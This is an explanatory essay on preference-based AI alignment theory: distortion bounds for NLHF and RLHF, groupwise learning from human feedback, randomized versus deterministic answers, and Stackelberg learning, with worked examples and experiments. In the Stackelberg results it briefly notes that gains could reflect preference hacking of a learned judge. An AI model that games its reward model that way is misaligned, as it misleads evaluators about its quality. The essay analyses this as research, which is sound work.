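Counting how often a policy gives each group its favourite answer ignores how much the answer matters to them. A user who gets a second choice may be almost as satisfied as with the first, or not satisfied at all. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) therefore compares users' average utility under a trained policy with the highest average that any permitted policy could achieve. It proves that NLHF has the best possible worst case on this measure and that RLHF has a worse one. This is the strongest theoretical result in favour of the equilibrium objective, but it concerns the average over the whole population, which can be high while a minority gets nothing.

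### Noise that carries information

The model takes one prompt with a finite set of responses. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and picks y over y′ with probability

1/(1 + e^−β(u(y) − u(y′)))

Every user therefore follows a Bradley-Terry model with personal scores. The parameter β sets how reliably people pick the response they value more. It is the same for everyone and is unrelated to the blending weight in Nash-MD. At a β of 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, but picks a response that is only 0.1 better in 62%. The population's win rates are averages of many different logistic curves, and usually no single reward model reproduces them.

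People make more mistakes when they care less, so their error rate is evidence of how strongly they prefer one response to another. Suppose 51% of users value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the other 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. If everyone always picked the response they valued more, A would win 51% of comparisons and the equilibrium policy would always answer A. Average utility would be 0.005, compared with 0.49 if the policy always answered B. But at a β of 5, the nearly indifferent majority picks A only 51% of the time, and B wins 74% of all comparisons. The equilibrium policy then always answers B, because it follows the majority of comparisons, which in this model can differ from the preference of the majority of people.

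Distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the learned policy. A distortion of 2 means that users get, on average, half the utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over all populations, and their main results assume unlimited comparisons. They impose the KL penalty as a fixed limit, so the learned policy and the best permitted policy must both stay within the same KL divergence of the reference policy.

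### What comparisons cannot reveal

If a user's probability of picking a response rose linearly with the utility gap, the population's win rate for y over y′ would depend only on the gap between the two responses' average utilities, and the response with the highest average would beat every other. Halpern and colleagues note that no other relationship guarantees this. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so strong preferences count for too little. At a β of 5, a gap of 0.1 moves a user's probability 0.12 away from one half, while a gap of 1, ten times as large, moves it 0.49, only about four times as far.

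Gölz and colleagues use this flattening to construct a population whose best response no training method can identify from one comparison per user. In an example with 100 responses, about 19.9% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80.1% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With β at 5, the small group's strong preference for A exactly offsets the large group's weak preference against it, so comparisons between any two responses split evenly. The data are then equivalent to fair coin tosses, and a method can only guess which response is best. A would give users an average value of 0.199, and any other response would give them 0.080. Guessing gives an average of 0.081 and a distortion of about 2.45.

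As in the earlier examples, a second comparison from each user would help. If users compared A with two different responses, and each user's two answers were independent given their utilities, about 31% would pick A both times, compared with 25% if they chose by coin toss. Gölz and colleagues therefore limit their result for arbitrary methods to one comparison per user. With more comparisons, the same bound still holds for any method that gives a response no more than an equal share of the probability when that response loses to every other. NLHF and idealized RLHF are both such methods, so collecting more answers from each user does not improve their worst case.

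### The bounds

The table gives the worst-case distortion of each method. The term o(1) shrinks to zero as β grows, O(β²) means growth no faster than a constant times β², and e^Ω(β) means at least exponential growth in β. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

| Method | No KL constraint | With a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | (1/2 + o(1))β | (1/2 + o(1))β |
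| RLHF | At least (1 − o(1))β, at most O(β²) | At least e^Ω(β), or unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least (1/2 + o(1))β | At least (1/2 + o(1))β |

For NLHF, the exact worst case is (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). Gölz and colleagues also give explicit lower and upper bounds for RLHF without a KL constraint, with a gap between them. The next table evaluates all three formulas.

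| β | User picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF, worst case | Share of best average utility guaranteed by NLHF | RLHF, worst case lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% | 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% | 1.45 and 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% | 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% | 8.03 and 25.0 |

The guarantee weakens as people become more consistent, because a perfectly consistent user's choices don't show how strongly they prefer one response to another. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might pick the worst possible response over the best about 1% of the time, which implies a β of about 4.60 and a distortion of at most 2.34 for NLHF.

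### Why the equilibrium meets the bound

The proof replaces the logistic curve with two straight lines, one for users who prefer the policy's response and one for users who prefer its opponent's. Here σ is the logistic function, z is β times the utility gap, and U is average utility.

1. Where z is positive, the curve bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at zero, which has a slope of 1/4.
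2. Where z is negative, the curve bends upwards, so it lies below the chord that joins its values at −β and 0. The chord's slope is ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, which is never more than 1/4.
3. Utilities are never negative, so a single inequality covers both cases: a user's probability of picking y over y′, less one half, is at most β(u(y)/4 − ℓ · u(y′)).
4. The right-hand side is linear in the utilities. Averaging over users and over the responses that two policies produce gives P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ β(U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π′)).
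5. Let π be the equilibrium policy and π′ the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy loses to no permitted policy, so the left-hand side is at least zero, and U(π′)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ).

At a β of 5, the inequality in the fourth step reads

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 · U(π) − 0.493 · U(π′)

The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times the equilibrium policy's. This bound applies whichever policy is best, because the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

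The last step does not carry over to RLHF, because the response with the highest Borda score may lose to the best one in a direct comparison. The argument for RLHF must therefore use the average quality of the responses in the data as an intermediate step and apply the inequality twice. This squares the factor and gives the upper ends of the ranges in the table.

A KL constraint doesn't affect the proof for NLHF as long as both players face the same one. The result also carries over to the penalty that developers use in practice. As before, no opponent gets more than one half in the penalized game, so

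P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 + τ · (KL(π* ‖ μ) − KL(π ‖ μ))

The equilibrium policy π* therefore wins at least half the time against every policy that is no further from the reference policy μ than it is. This guarantee is weak when the penalty is strong, because π* then stays close to μ and is compared only with policies at least as close, which may all be poor.

### The case against RLHF depends on mismatched data

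The exponential result for RLHF comes from an example with three responses, which can be worked through at a β of 5.

| | Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

C is clearly the best response, but the reference policy almost never produces it and instead splits its probability between A and B. The KL budget is too small to make C common but large enough to move nearly all of that probability onto either A or B. Users pick A over B 71% of the time, so the equilibrium policy nearly always answers A.

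Suppose, however, that C appears 200 times as often as A or B in the comparison data. A reward model then learns about A and B almost entirely from their comparisons with C. B wins 3.6% of these because its few supporters strongly prefer it, and A wins 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores B slightly higher, RLHF moves nearly all the probability to B, and users get an average of 0.03 instead of a possible 0.194, a distortion of about 6.5. The distortion rises to 500 if β is 10, the minority is 0.02% of users, A is worth 0.1 to the majority, and C is even more common in the data.

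The example requires a response that is common in the comparison data but that the reference policy almost never gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch, rather than disagreement among users, causes the exponential loss. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The analysis covers RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates extreme scores before the policy trains on them. In a representative regime, distortion grows in proportion to βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. When the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant times β, the same order as NLHF's. The 2026 paper's plain-language summary calls the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

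Developers who collect comparisons of the reference policy's own responses have no such mismatch. Those who reuse a public dataset of other models' responses may have a large one, because a policy can give a particular long response a tiny probability. NLHF has the advantage of keeping its bound in both cases, but the later result shows that ordinary RLHF does not always fail exponentially when users disagree.

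### How much the guarantee is worth

The bounds are for the least favourable population, so the 39% at a β of 5 doesn't predict what users would get. It also doesn't predict that NLHF would beat RLHF on any particular population, since two methods with different worst cases can choose the same response for nearly every other population.

The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. In the population with 100 responses, halving every utility, adding 0.5 and doubling β to 10 leaves all comparison probabilities unchanged, but A now gives an average utility of 0.599 and the other responses give 0.540. Before the change, the other responses gave users less than half as much utility as A on average, and now they give about 90% as much. Which ratio is right depends on whether the worst response has no value to users or still has some, and comparisons cannot determine that.

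A more practical weakness is the assumption that everyone has the same β. Carelessness and indifference both make a person's choices look random. If one group of annotators clicks through its comparisons quickly and another labels carefully, the model assigns the first group weaker preferences, and the equilibrium gives those preferences less influence.

The guarantee also assumes that the population's preferences are known, so errors in a learned preference model weaken it. Estimating every win rate separately, without such a model, takes a lot of data. In the finite-sample version of the theorem, with one comparison per user and equally common responses, the error term is small only when the number of users is well above the square of the number of responses. A thousand possible responses would require far more than a million users for a single prompt. A language model therefore has to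 generalize between similar responses, which the theorem does not cover.

### A good average and an ignored minority

Suppose 90% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 10% value A at 0 and B at 1. The equilibrium policy always answers A. Its average utility is 0.9, the highest any single policy for everyone can achieve, so its distortion is exactly 1. But the minority's average utility is 0. The proof cannot be repeated for the minority alone, because it requires that no other policy beat the equilibrium policy, which is true only across the whole population. Within the minority, at a β of 5, users prefer B to the policy's answer 99.3% of the time. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a diverse population.

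*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups by letting the policy depend on who is asking. Developers of services with user accounts can work out which groups a user belongs to from information they already have, such as settings, custom instructions and stored memories. They could solve a separate preference game for each group if no groups overlapped, but one person may be over 45, a parent and new to a subject, and still receives only one answer. Solving a separate game for every combination of memberships would spread the data too thinly, since ten groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations.

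Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), avoids this by giving each group its own distribution over responses and its own weight. The distributions start at the reference policy, and the weights start equal. Training then repeats the following steps.

1. A user arrives, and the algorithm averages the distributions of the groups that the user belongs to, using the current weights and learning rates. This average is the current policy for that user.
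2. The user compares two responses. In the active version of the algorithm, one comes from the current policy and the other is drawn at random from the rest.
3. The winner receives a positive score and the loser a negative one, set so that the current policy's own average score is zero. If the policy gave the winner a probability of 0.2 and the loser 0.3, the scores are 0.6 and −0.4.
4. Every group that includes the user moves probability towards the winner and away from the loser.
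5. A group's weight rises if its own distribution would have scored better than the current policy. A distribution that gave the winner 0.5 and the loser 0.1 would have scored 0.26, so its group gains influence over users like this one.

The final policy averages the policies from all rounds. If a group's own distribution kept outscoring the shared policy, that group would keep gaining weight, but the total weight is bounded, so this cannot continue for long. Each group's distribution also comes to do nearly as well on that group as any fixed distribution could, so no fixed distribution beats the final policy by much within any group. The tangent and chord argument then applies to each group separately. With enough comparisons, every group's distortion, measured against the best single distribution for that group, is at most the factor that NLHF guarantees for the population, which is 2.53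 at a β of 5.

The bound improves when members of a group agree. Suppose that giving every member a personal favourite would produce an average utility of 0.90, and the group's best single distribution produces 0.85. Another theorem in the paper then guarantees the group at least 0.77 at a β of 5, apart from statistical error, compared with 0.34 under the general bound. The same theorem applies to the equilibrium policy when the group is the whole population, so NLHF also loses little on prompts where nearly everyone wants similar answers. But Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the general factor without informative groups.

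The guarantee covers only the groups that developers name before training, so an unlisted minority is protected only through the larger groups its members belong to. The number of comparisons required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest one, so including a small group requires more data.

### Coffee ratings and simulated comparisons

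Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to utilities between 0 and 1. They used 375 respondents to help choose the groups and the remaining 3,369 for the experiment. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

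For each respondent in the training data, the researchers simulated one comparison between two coffees. They picked the coffee the respondent had rated higher as the winner and broke ties at random. The algorithms received these comparisons and each respondent's group, but not the ratings. The researchers then used the ratings of respondents outside the training data to measure how well each policy served each group. They ran a second study in the same way with synthetic ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over repeated runs.

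| Policy | Coffee | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal probability for every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means the worst-served group got about 78% of the utility that its best single distribution would have given it. Under GLHF the figure was about 93%. GLHF with a single group did little better than NLHF, so most of the gain came from using group membership rather than other features of the algorithm.

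On coffee, NLHF also served its worst-off group less well than random choice did, although its distortion for the whole population was almost perfect at 1.005, compared with 0.992 for GLHF. (Values below 1 are possible because GLHF can treat users differently and the benchmark cannot.) NLHF raised average utility by moving towards coffees that most people liked, which lowered the utility of several subgroups. When Brodkey and colleagues allowed the policies to move further from equal probabilities, NLHF improved for the whole population but became worse for older respondents, women and people with less expertise, while GLHF improved for its worst-served group. Random choice did badly in the synthetic study partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

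In the main experiments, the simulated users always chose the option they had rated higher. This corresponds to an infinite β, where the theory gives no guarantee, so the low distortion measured there does not confirm the bound. GLHF kept its advantage over NLHF when choices were noisier. At a β of 4, the worst-group distortion on coffee was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. GLHF also selected which pairs to ask about, while NLHF received random pairs. This explains little of the difference, because GLHF scored 1.11 at the same β when it learned from the same random pairs as NLHF.

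The choice of groups probably enlarged the gap. Brodkey and colleagues deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the population's, and they had explored the coffee data before settling on the final list. They compared GLHF only with policies that ignore group membership, so the results do not show that it beats other methods that use group membership.

Both studies are also very small by the standards of language models, and neither trained one. One study used four coffees, and the other used six fixed answers to a single question. Even at this size, there is far too little data for the statistical guarantee to apply. For the group aged 45 or over (14% of respondents), the formula requires about 1.35 million comparisons to ensure with 95% confidence that no alternative beats the policy by more than 55 to 45. Each training run had about 3,000.

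## Whether an assistant should answer at random

Suppose half of all users value response A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half value them the reverse. Brodkey and colleagues use this case to show the limits of a fixed lottery, which gives every user the same probabilities. If the policy answers A with probability p, the first half get an average utility of p and the second half get 1 − p, so the overall average is 1/2 whatever p is. A policy that depends on the user's type can give everyone a utility of 1.

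When users are evenly split between two answers, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) doesn't necessarily produce a policy that gives each answer half the time. Without a KL penalty, every policy is an equilibrium, because any two policies tie. Adding the penalty makes the reference policy the only equilibrium.

When the groups differ in size, a lottery can also disappoint more people than a single answer would. Suppose 90% of users want A and 10% want B. A proportional method, such as the one by Kim and colleagues, answers B 10% of the time. If 1,000 users each ask once, about 100 get B, but only about 10 of them wanted it. The other 90 wanted A, and about 90 users who wanted B get A. That makes about 180 disappointed users, compared with 100 if the policy always answers A. In return, each user who wants B has a 10% chance of getting it instead of no chance.

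### Conflicting, wrong and unrepeatable answers

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object that the randomness of the Nash solution can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. In the earlier cycle of 100 annotators, the equilibrium policy answers A 25%, B 50% and C 25% of the time. Two people who ask the same question, or one person who asks it twice, will get different answers 62.5% of the time. This hardly matters if the question is about a favourite colour, but two employees who ask whether to report the same incident could get opposite advice. A developer could tie the random draw to the user's account, so that each person gets the same answer to the same question. The two employees could still get different advice, though, and rewording the question might trigger a new draw.

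Randomness is harder to defend when a question has a right answer. A KL penalty leaves wrong answers some probability even when a majority prefers the right one to every alternative. Suppose the reference policy gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time and a correct one otherwise, and 95% of annotators prefer the correct one. With τ at 0.1, the equilibrium policy still gives the dangerous answer about 110 times in a million. RLHF with a τ of 0.405, which treats a 60/40 split the same way, would give it about 7 times in a million. Unanimous annotators would lower the equilibrium policy's rate only to about 70 in a million, because a win probability cannot exceed 1. At the τ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used, the equilibrium policy would practically never give the dangerous answer.

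A smaller penalty doesn't help if the dangerous answer is part of a majority cycle. Suppose C in the 100-annotator cycle contains an error that its supporters didn't notice. The equilibrium policy answers C a quarter of the time, however small τ is. Reward maximization would do worse. It would always answer C, because C has the highest Borda score. Under either method, a developer who spots the error can block C with a separate rule. With C gone, A beats B, so the equilibrium policy stops randomizing and always answers A.

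A randomized policy is also harder to audit. If a policy always gives the same response to a prompt, one sample shows what it does. To show with 95% confidence that a randomized policy gives a dangerous answer to one prompt less than once in 10,000 times, an auditor needs about 30,000 samples without a failure. Estimating how often it gives a response with a true share of 25%, to within three percentage points, takes about 800 samples. If a user complains about a bad answer, the developer may not be able to reproduce it without a record of the random draw. In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, Rivest and Shen recommend maximal lotteries for practical use in elections, but list the lack of a clear way to audit them efficiently as a drawback. They add that many other ranked voting systems share this problem.

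Defenders of NLHF can reply that language models already sample their answers, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume in their voting-rule argument, so developers and auditors face these problems whatever the training objective. But a developer who wants consistent answers from an RLHF model can turn sampling down or off and usually keep the response that training favoured. Doing the same to a policy with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% would discard the mixture meant to represent disagreement. It might also miss the most probable answer, because choosing the most likely word at each step doesn't always produce the most likely response.

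### Lotteries in elections

Social choice theorists have debated for decades whether it is acceptable to decide by lottery. In their paper on merging electorates and grouping similar options, Brandl and colleagues concede that many people would see a lottery for the US presidency as a failure of democracy. They think a lottery is more acceptable when a small group votes repeatedly on minor matters, such as where to have lunch or which song to play next. They also point out that the ancient Athenians chose officials by lot and widely regarded this as a principal feature of democracy.

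The main argument for answering at random is that it is fair before the draw. If half of the voters prefer A and half prefer B, any fixed choice favours one side for no good reason, while a coin toss gives both sides the same chance. Random answers are more attractive when there are many questions. A user who asks 100 evenly contested questions, each settled by its own coin toss, will get the preferred answer about 50 times, give or take 5. Someone who asks a single question about a medical decision has only one toss, with an even chance of not getting the preferred answer at all. Brandl and colleagues note that when a decision is not repeated often, risk-averse people may prefer a guaranteed outcome to a lottery with a better expected result.

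An assistant handles both kinds of question, and NLHF does not guarantee a fair coin toss between tied answers. When several lotteries are optimal, Rivest and Shen choose the most balanced one, which has the smallest sum of squared probabilities. In a two-way tie, this gives an even split, whereas the KL penalty in NLHF selects the reference policy's split, which might be 90/10.

Variety is easier to justify in creative work, because users who ask for a story or a slogan rarely need everyone to get the same one. Halpern and colleagues say in their survey that sampling from a mixture of policies over repeated use preserves the diversity of the population's preferences and counters the tendency of trained models to repeat a few high-reward responses. This supports mixing in general, but not the equilibrium's weights in particular, and on prompts with a Condorcet winner the unpenalized equilibrium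 always gives the same response.

The most direct argument for the equilibrium concerns majority cycles. Halpern and colleagues observe that a policy with a single answer has to go against a majority somewhere in the cycle. In the 100-annotator cycle, 70 people prefer C to A, 60 prefer A to B, and 60 prefer B to C. Rivest and Shen generalize the point to voting rules. For any deterministic rule, there is another rule whose outcomes voters prefer on average, but this is not true of some randomized rules.

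In a passage that Rivest and Shen quote, the economist Roger Myerson argues against randomization. He says that a random outcome depends on factors unrelated to voters' preferences and, citing the political scientist William Riker, that it therefore cannot be a pure expression of their will. Rivest and Shen reply that Myerson and Riker "have it backwards", because voting rules can carry out the voters' will better if they use chance. Rivest and Shen are right about the lottery before the draw, since no other policy beats it on average, but Myerson and Riker are right about the result, because the user receives one answer and a majority would still prefer a different one.

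Rivest and Shen also simulated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters. They placed candidates and voters at random on a sphere, and each voter ranked the candidates by distance. About 64% of the elections had a Condorcet winner. The table compares five deterministic rules with the maximal lottery and with a deterministic variant that always picks the lottery's most probable candidate. The net lead is the average number of voters per election who preferred the lottery's or variant's winner, minus the average number who preferred the other rule's winner.

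| Voting rule | How often its winner had a chance in the lottery | Net lead of the lottery | Net lead of the deterministic variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices) | 55.2% | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Instant runoff | 73.0% | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Borda | 89.1% | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Minimax (smallest worst defeat) | 99.2% | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Schulze | 99.5% | 0.01 | 0.14 |

In these elections the lottery gained almost nothing over the best deterministic rules, and only a quarter of a vote in 100 over Borda, the rule that an idealized reward model follows. This is partly because any candidate with a positive probability in the lottery ties with it on average. The deterministic variant did slightly better than the lottery against all five rules, but a rival who knew its choice could always beat it in a cycle. In the 100-annotator cycle it picks B, so the rival would pick A and win 60 to 40.

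Protection against such a rival may matter in a contest between political parties, but a user with a question is not trying to exploit the assistant's choice. However, always giving a single answer from a cycle would lose the limit on distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved for NLHF. That limit depends on the equilibrium policy not losing to the policy with the highest average utility, and a single answer can lose to it.

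Randomization may also be rarer than the debate suggests. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker report in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* that maximal lottery schemes often do not randomize at all, especially with few alternatives. In their simulations with up to 21 alternatives, the lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four on average, under assumptions they consider reasonable. If prompts resembled the simulated elections in this respect, both the objections to random answers and the supposed benefit to minorities would apply to few of them.

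### A game in which one player moves first

Pásztor and colleagues propose a different game that can avoid the lottery. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), a Leader answers the prompt first. A Follower then sees that answer and tries to give one that annotators prefer. The Leader's payoff is the probability that annotators prefer its answer to the Follower's. Without KL penalties, the Leader solves

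max over π of E[min over y′ of P(y ≻ y′)]

where y is a response drawn from the Leader's policy π. Each response therefore has a fixed value, its win rate against its most successful rival. A random policy earns the average of these values, which cannot exceed the highest one, so the Leader gains nothing by randomizing. In the ordinary preference game, the opponent has to choose without seeing the response, which is why mixing can help there.

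The Leader follows the minimax rule in the table above and chooses the response whose worst defeat is smallest. This is also the response with the highest u in the method of Kim and colleagues. Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B 65 to 35, B beats C 75 to 25, and C beats A 60 to 40. The equilibrium policy answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The Leader always answers A, because A's loss to C is smaller than B's loss to A or C's loss to B. The Follower replies to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A.

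Pásztor and colleagues suggest using the Follower when a user rejects an answer and asks for another. The table shows how many people in this example would have seen their favourite response after one, two and three answers.

| Method | One answer | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, then Follower | 40.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Independent draws from the equilibrium policy | 34.5% | 55.4% | 68.5% |
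| Draws from the equilibrium policy without repeats | 34.5% | 67.4% | 100% |

The Follower does better than independent draws because it moves around the cycle instead of repeating itself. But a system that drew from the equilibrium policy and skipped answers it had already given would do about as well, so this advantage does not require a new game.

The Follower also fails the minority when a question has two competing answers. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, and the Leader answers A. The Follower ties if it repeats A and wins only 40% of the time if it answers B, so its best reply is A. A user who wanted B and asked for something better would get A twice.

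The solution is deterministic only without KL penalties, and it may not be unique. In an evenly balanced three-way cycle, for example, any mixture is as good for the Leader as any single answer. Pásztor and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution when both players are penalized, but the Leader then keeps some probability on every response the reference policy could give. The objection about rare dangerous answers therefore applies to the penalized version of this game too.

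Pásztor and colleagues trained one language model to play both Leader and Follower. As the Follower, the model sees the prompt, the Leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. Each training step adjusts both players to win more often against each other. The Follower's step size is larger so that it can keep up with the Leader's changes. They started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, and estimated preferences from the HelpSteer2 dataset. They compared their method with two baselines, Nash-MD and RLOO, the latter an RLHF algorithm related to REINFORCE. The table gives win rates according to the learned preference model.

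| Policy | Against the starting model | Against RLOO | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | | 39.3% |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | |
| SLHF, Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| SLHF, Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The Leader's first answers were about as good as Nash-MD's, so moving to the sequential game reduced quality little, if at all, by this measure. The Follower's answers were better, but each one needs a second round of generation. Extra computation alone does not explain the Follower's lead, because when Nash-MD's model revised its own answers, the new versions won only 49.3% of comparisons with the originals. The Follower's revisions of other models' answers won 66.5% of comparisons with RLOO's originals and 60.0% with Nash-MD's. All these figures come from a learned preference model, so some of the gains could reflect preference hacking.

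Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the open Tulu 3 project, using a 70-billion-parameter language model as the judge. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
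| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| Tulu 3 trained with DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| SLHF, Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| SLHF, Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

Both SLHF policies beat the DPO model on the length-controlled scores, which Pásztor and colleagues emphasize, but the DPO model won on the other two measures. It had also learned from the outputs and feedback of stronger models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. The Follower followed instructions less reliably than the model it started from. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer context may be responsible, since the untrained model's score also fell, to 59.9%, when it acted as the Follower. None of these results measures how consistently the Leader answers a contested question, the property that would distinguish it from a Nash policy.

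### Answers that do not need a draw

A language model can also write a new response that covers the disagreement, which a voting rule choosing among fixed candidates cannot do. For systems with an ensemble of reward functions, Halpern and colleagues add a consensus statement to the earlier options, which were to show several answers, match one to the user, or draw one at random.

Extending the two-type example shows how these options compare. Suppose 60% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1, and everyone values a single answer that explains both views at 0.7.

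| Way of answering | Average utility | Users who get nothing of value |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 40% |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.52 | 48% |
| One answer that explains both views | 0.70 | None |
| Answer fitted to the user, 90% of guesses correct | 0.90 | 10% |

The lottery comes last on both measures, but the order of the other three depends on the invented figures. An answer that explains both views is less useful to someone who needs a decision, and a consensus statement may be too vague to help if the two sides agree on little. Showing A and B separately would let everyone find the answer they value, but they would have more to read.

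Preference training could find the combined answer, but only if it appears among the responses annotators compare. Even then, the equilibrium policy may not give it. Under the logistic choice model of Gölz and colleagues with a β of 5, annotators choose A over the combined answer in 50.2% of comparisons, so A is the Condorcet winner and the unpenalized equilibrium policy always gives A. If all pairs are equally common, the combined answer has the highest Borda score, so reward maximization selects it. If the majority were 59% instead of 60%, the combined answer would beat A and both methods would select it.

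When the assistant can tell what a user wants, tailoring the answer to that user works best. In the example, the average utility of guessing what the user wants equals the share of correct guesses, so guessing beats the combined answer only if more than 70% of guesses are right. Brodkey and colleagues' method uses known group membership to tailor answers, and a developer could also let the assistant ask users what they want. Pásztor and colleagues see a similar next step for their Follower, which currently revises an answer without learning what the user disliked about it.

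An assistant should not settle every disagreement by giving users what they already prefer. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow what users read and reinforce their existing views, and they report calls to limit it. The utilities in the two-type example leave out this harm because they count a response as good whenever the user values it. Judging responses this way is reasonable for tone or level of detail. On a question of fact, it would lead the assistant to give two groups of users conflicting answers, and at least one group would be misinformed.
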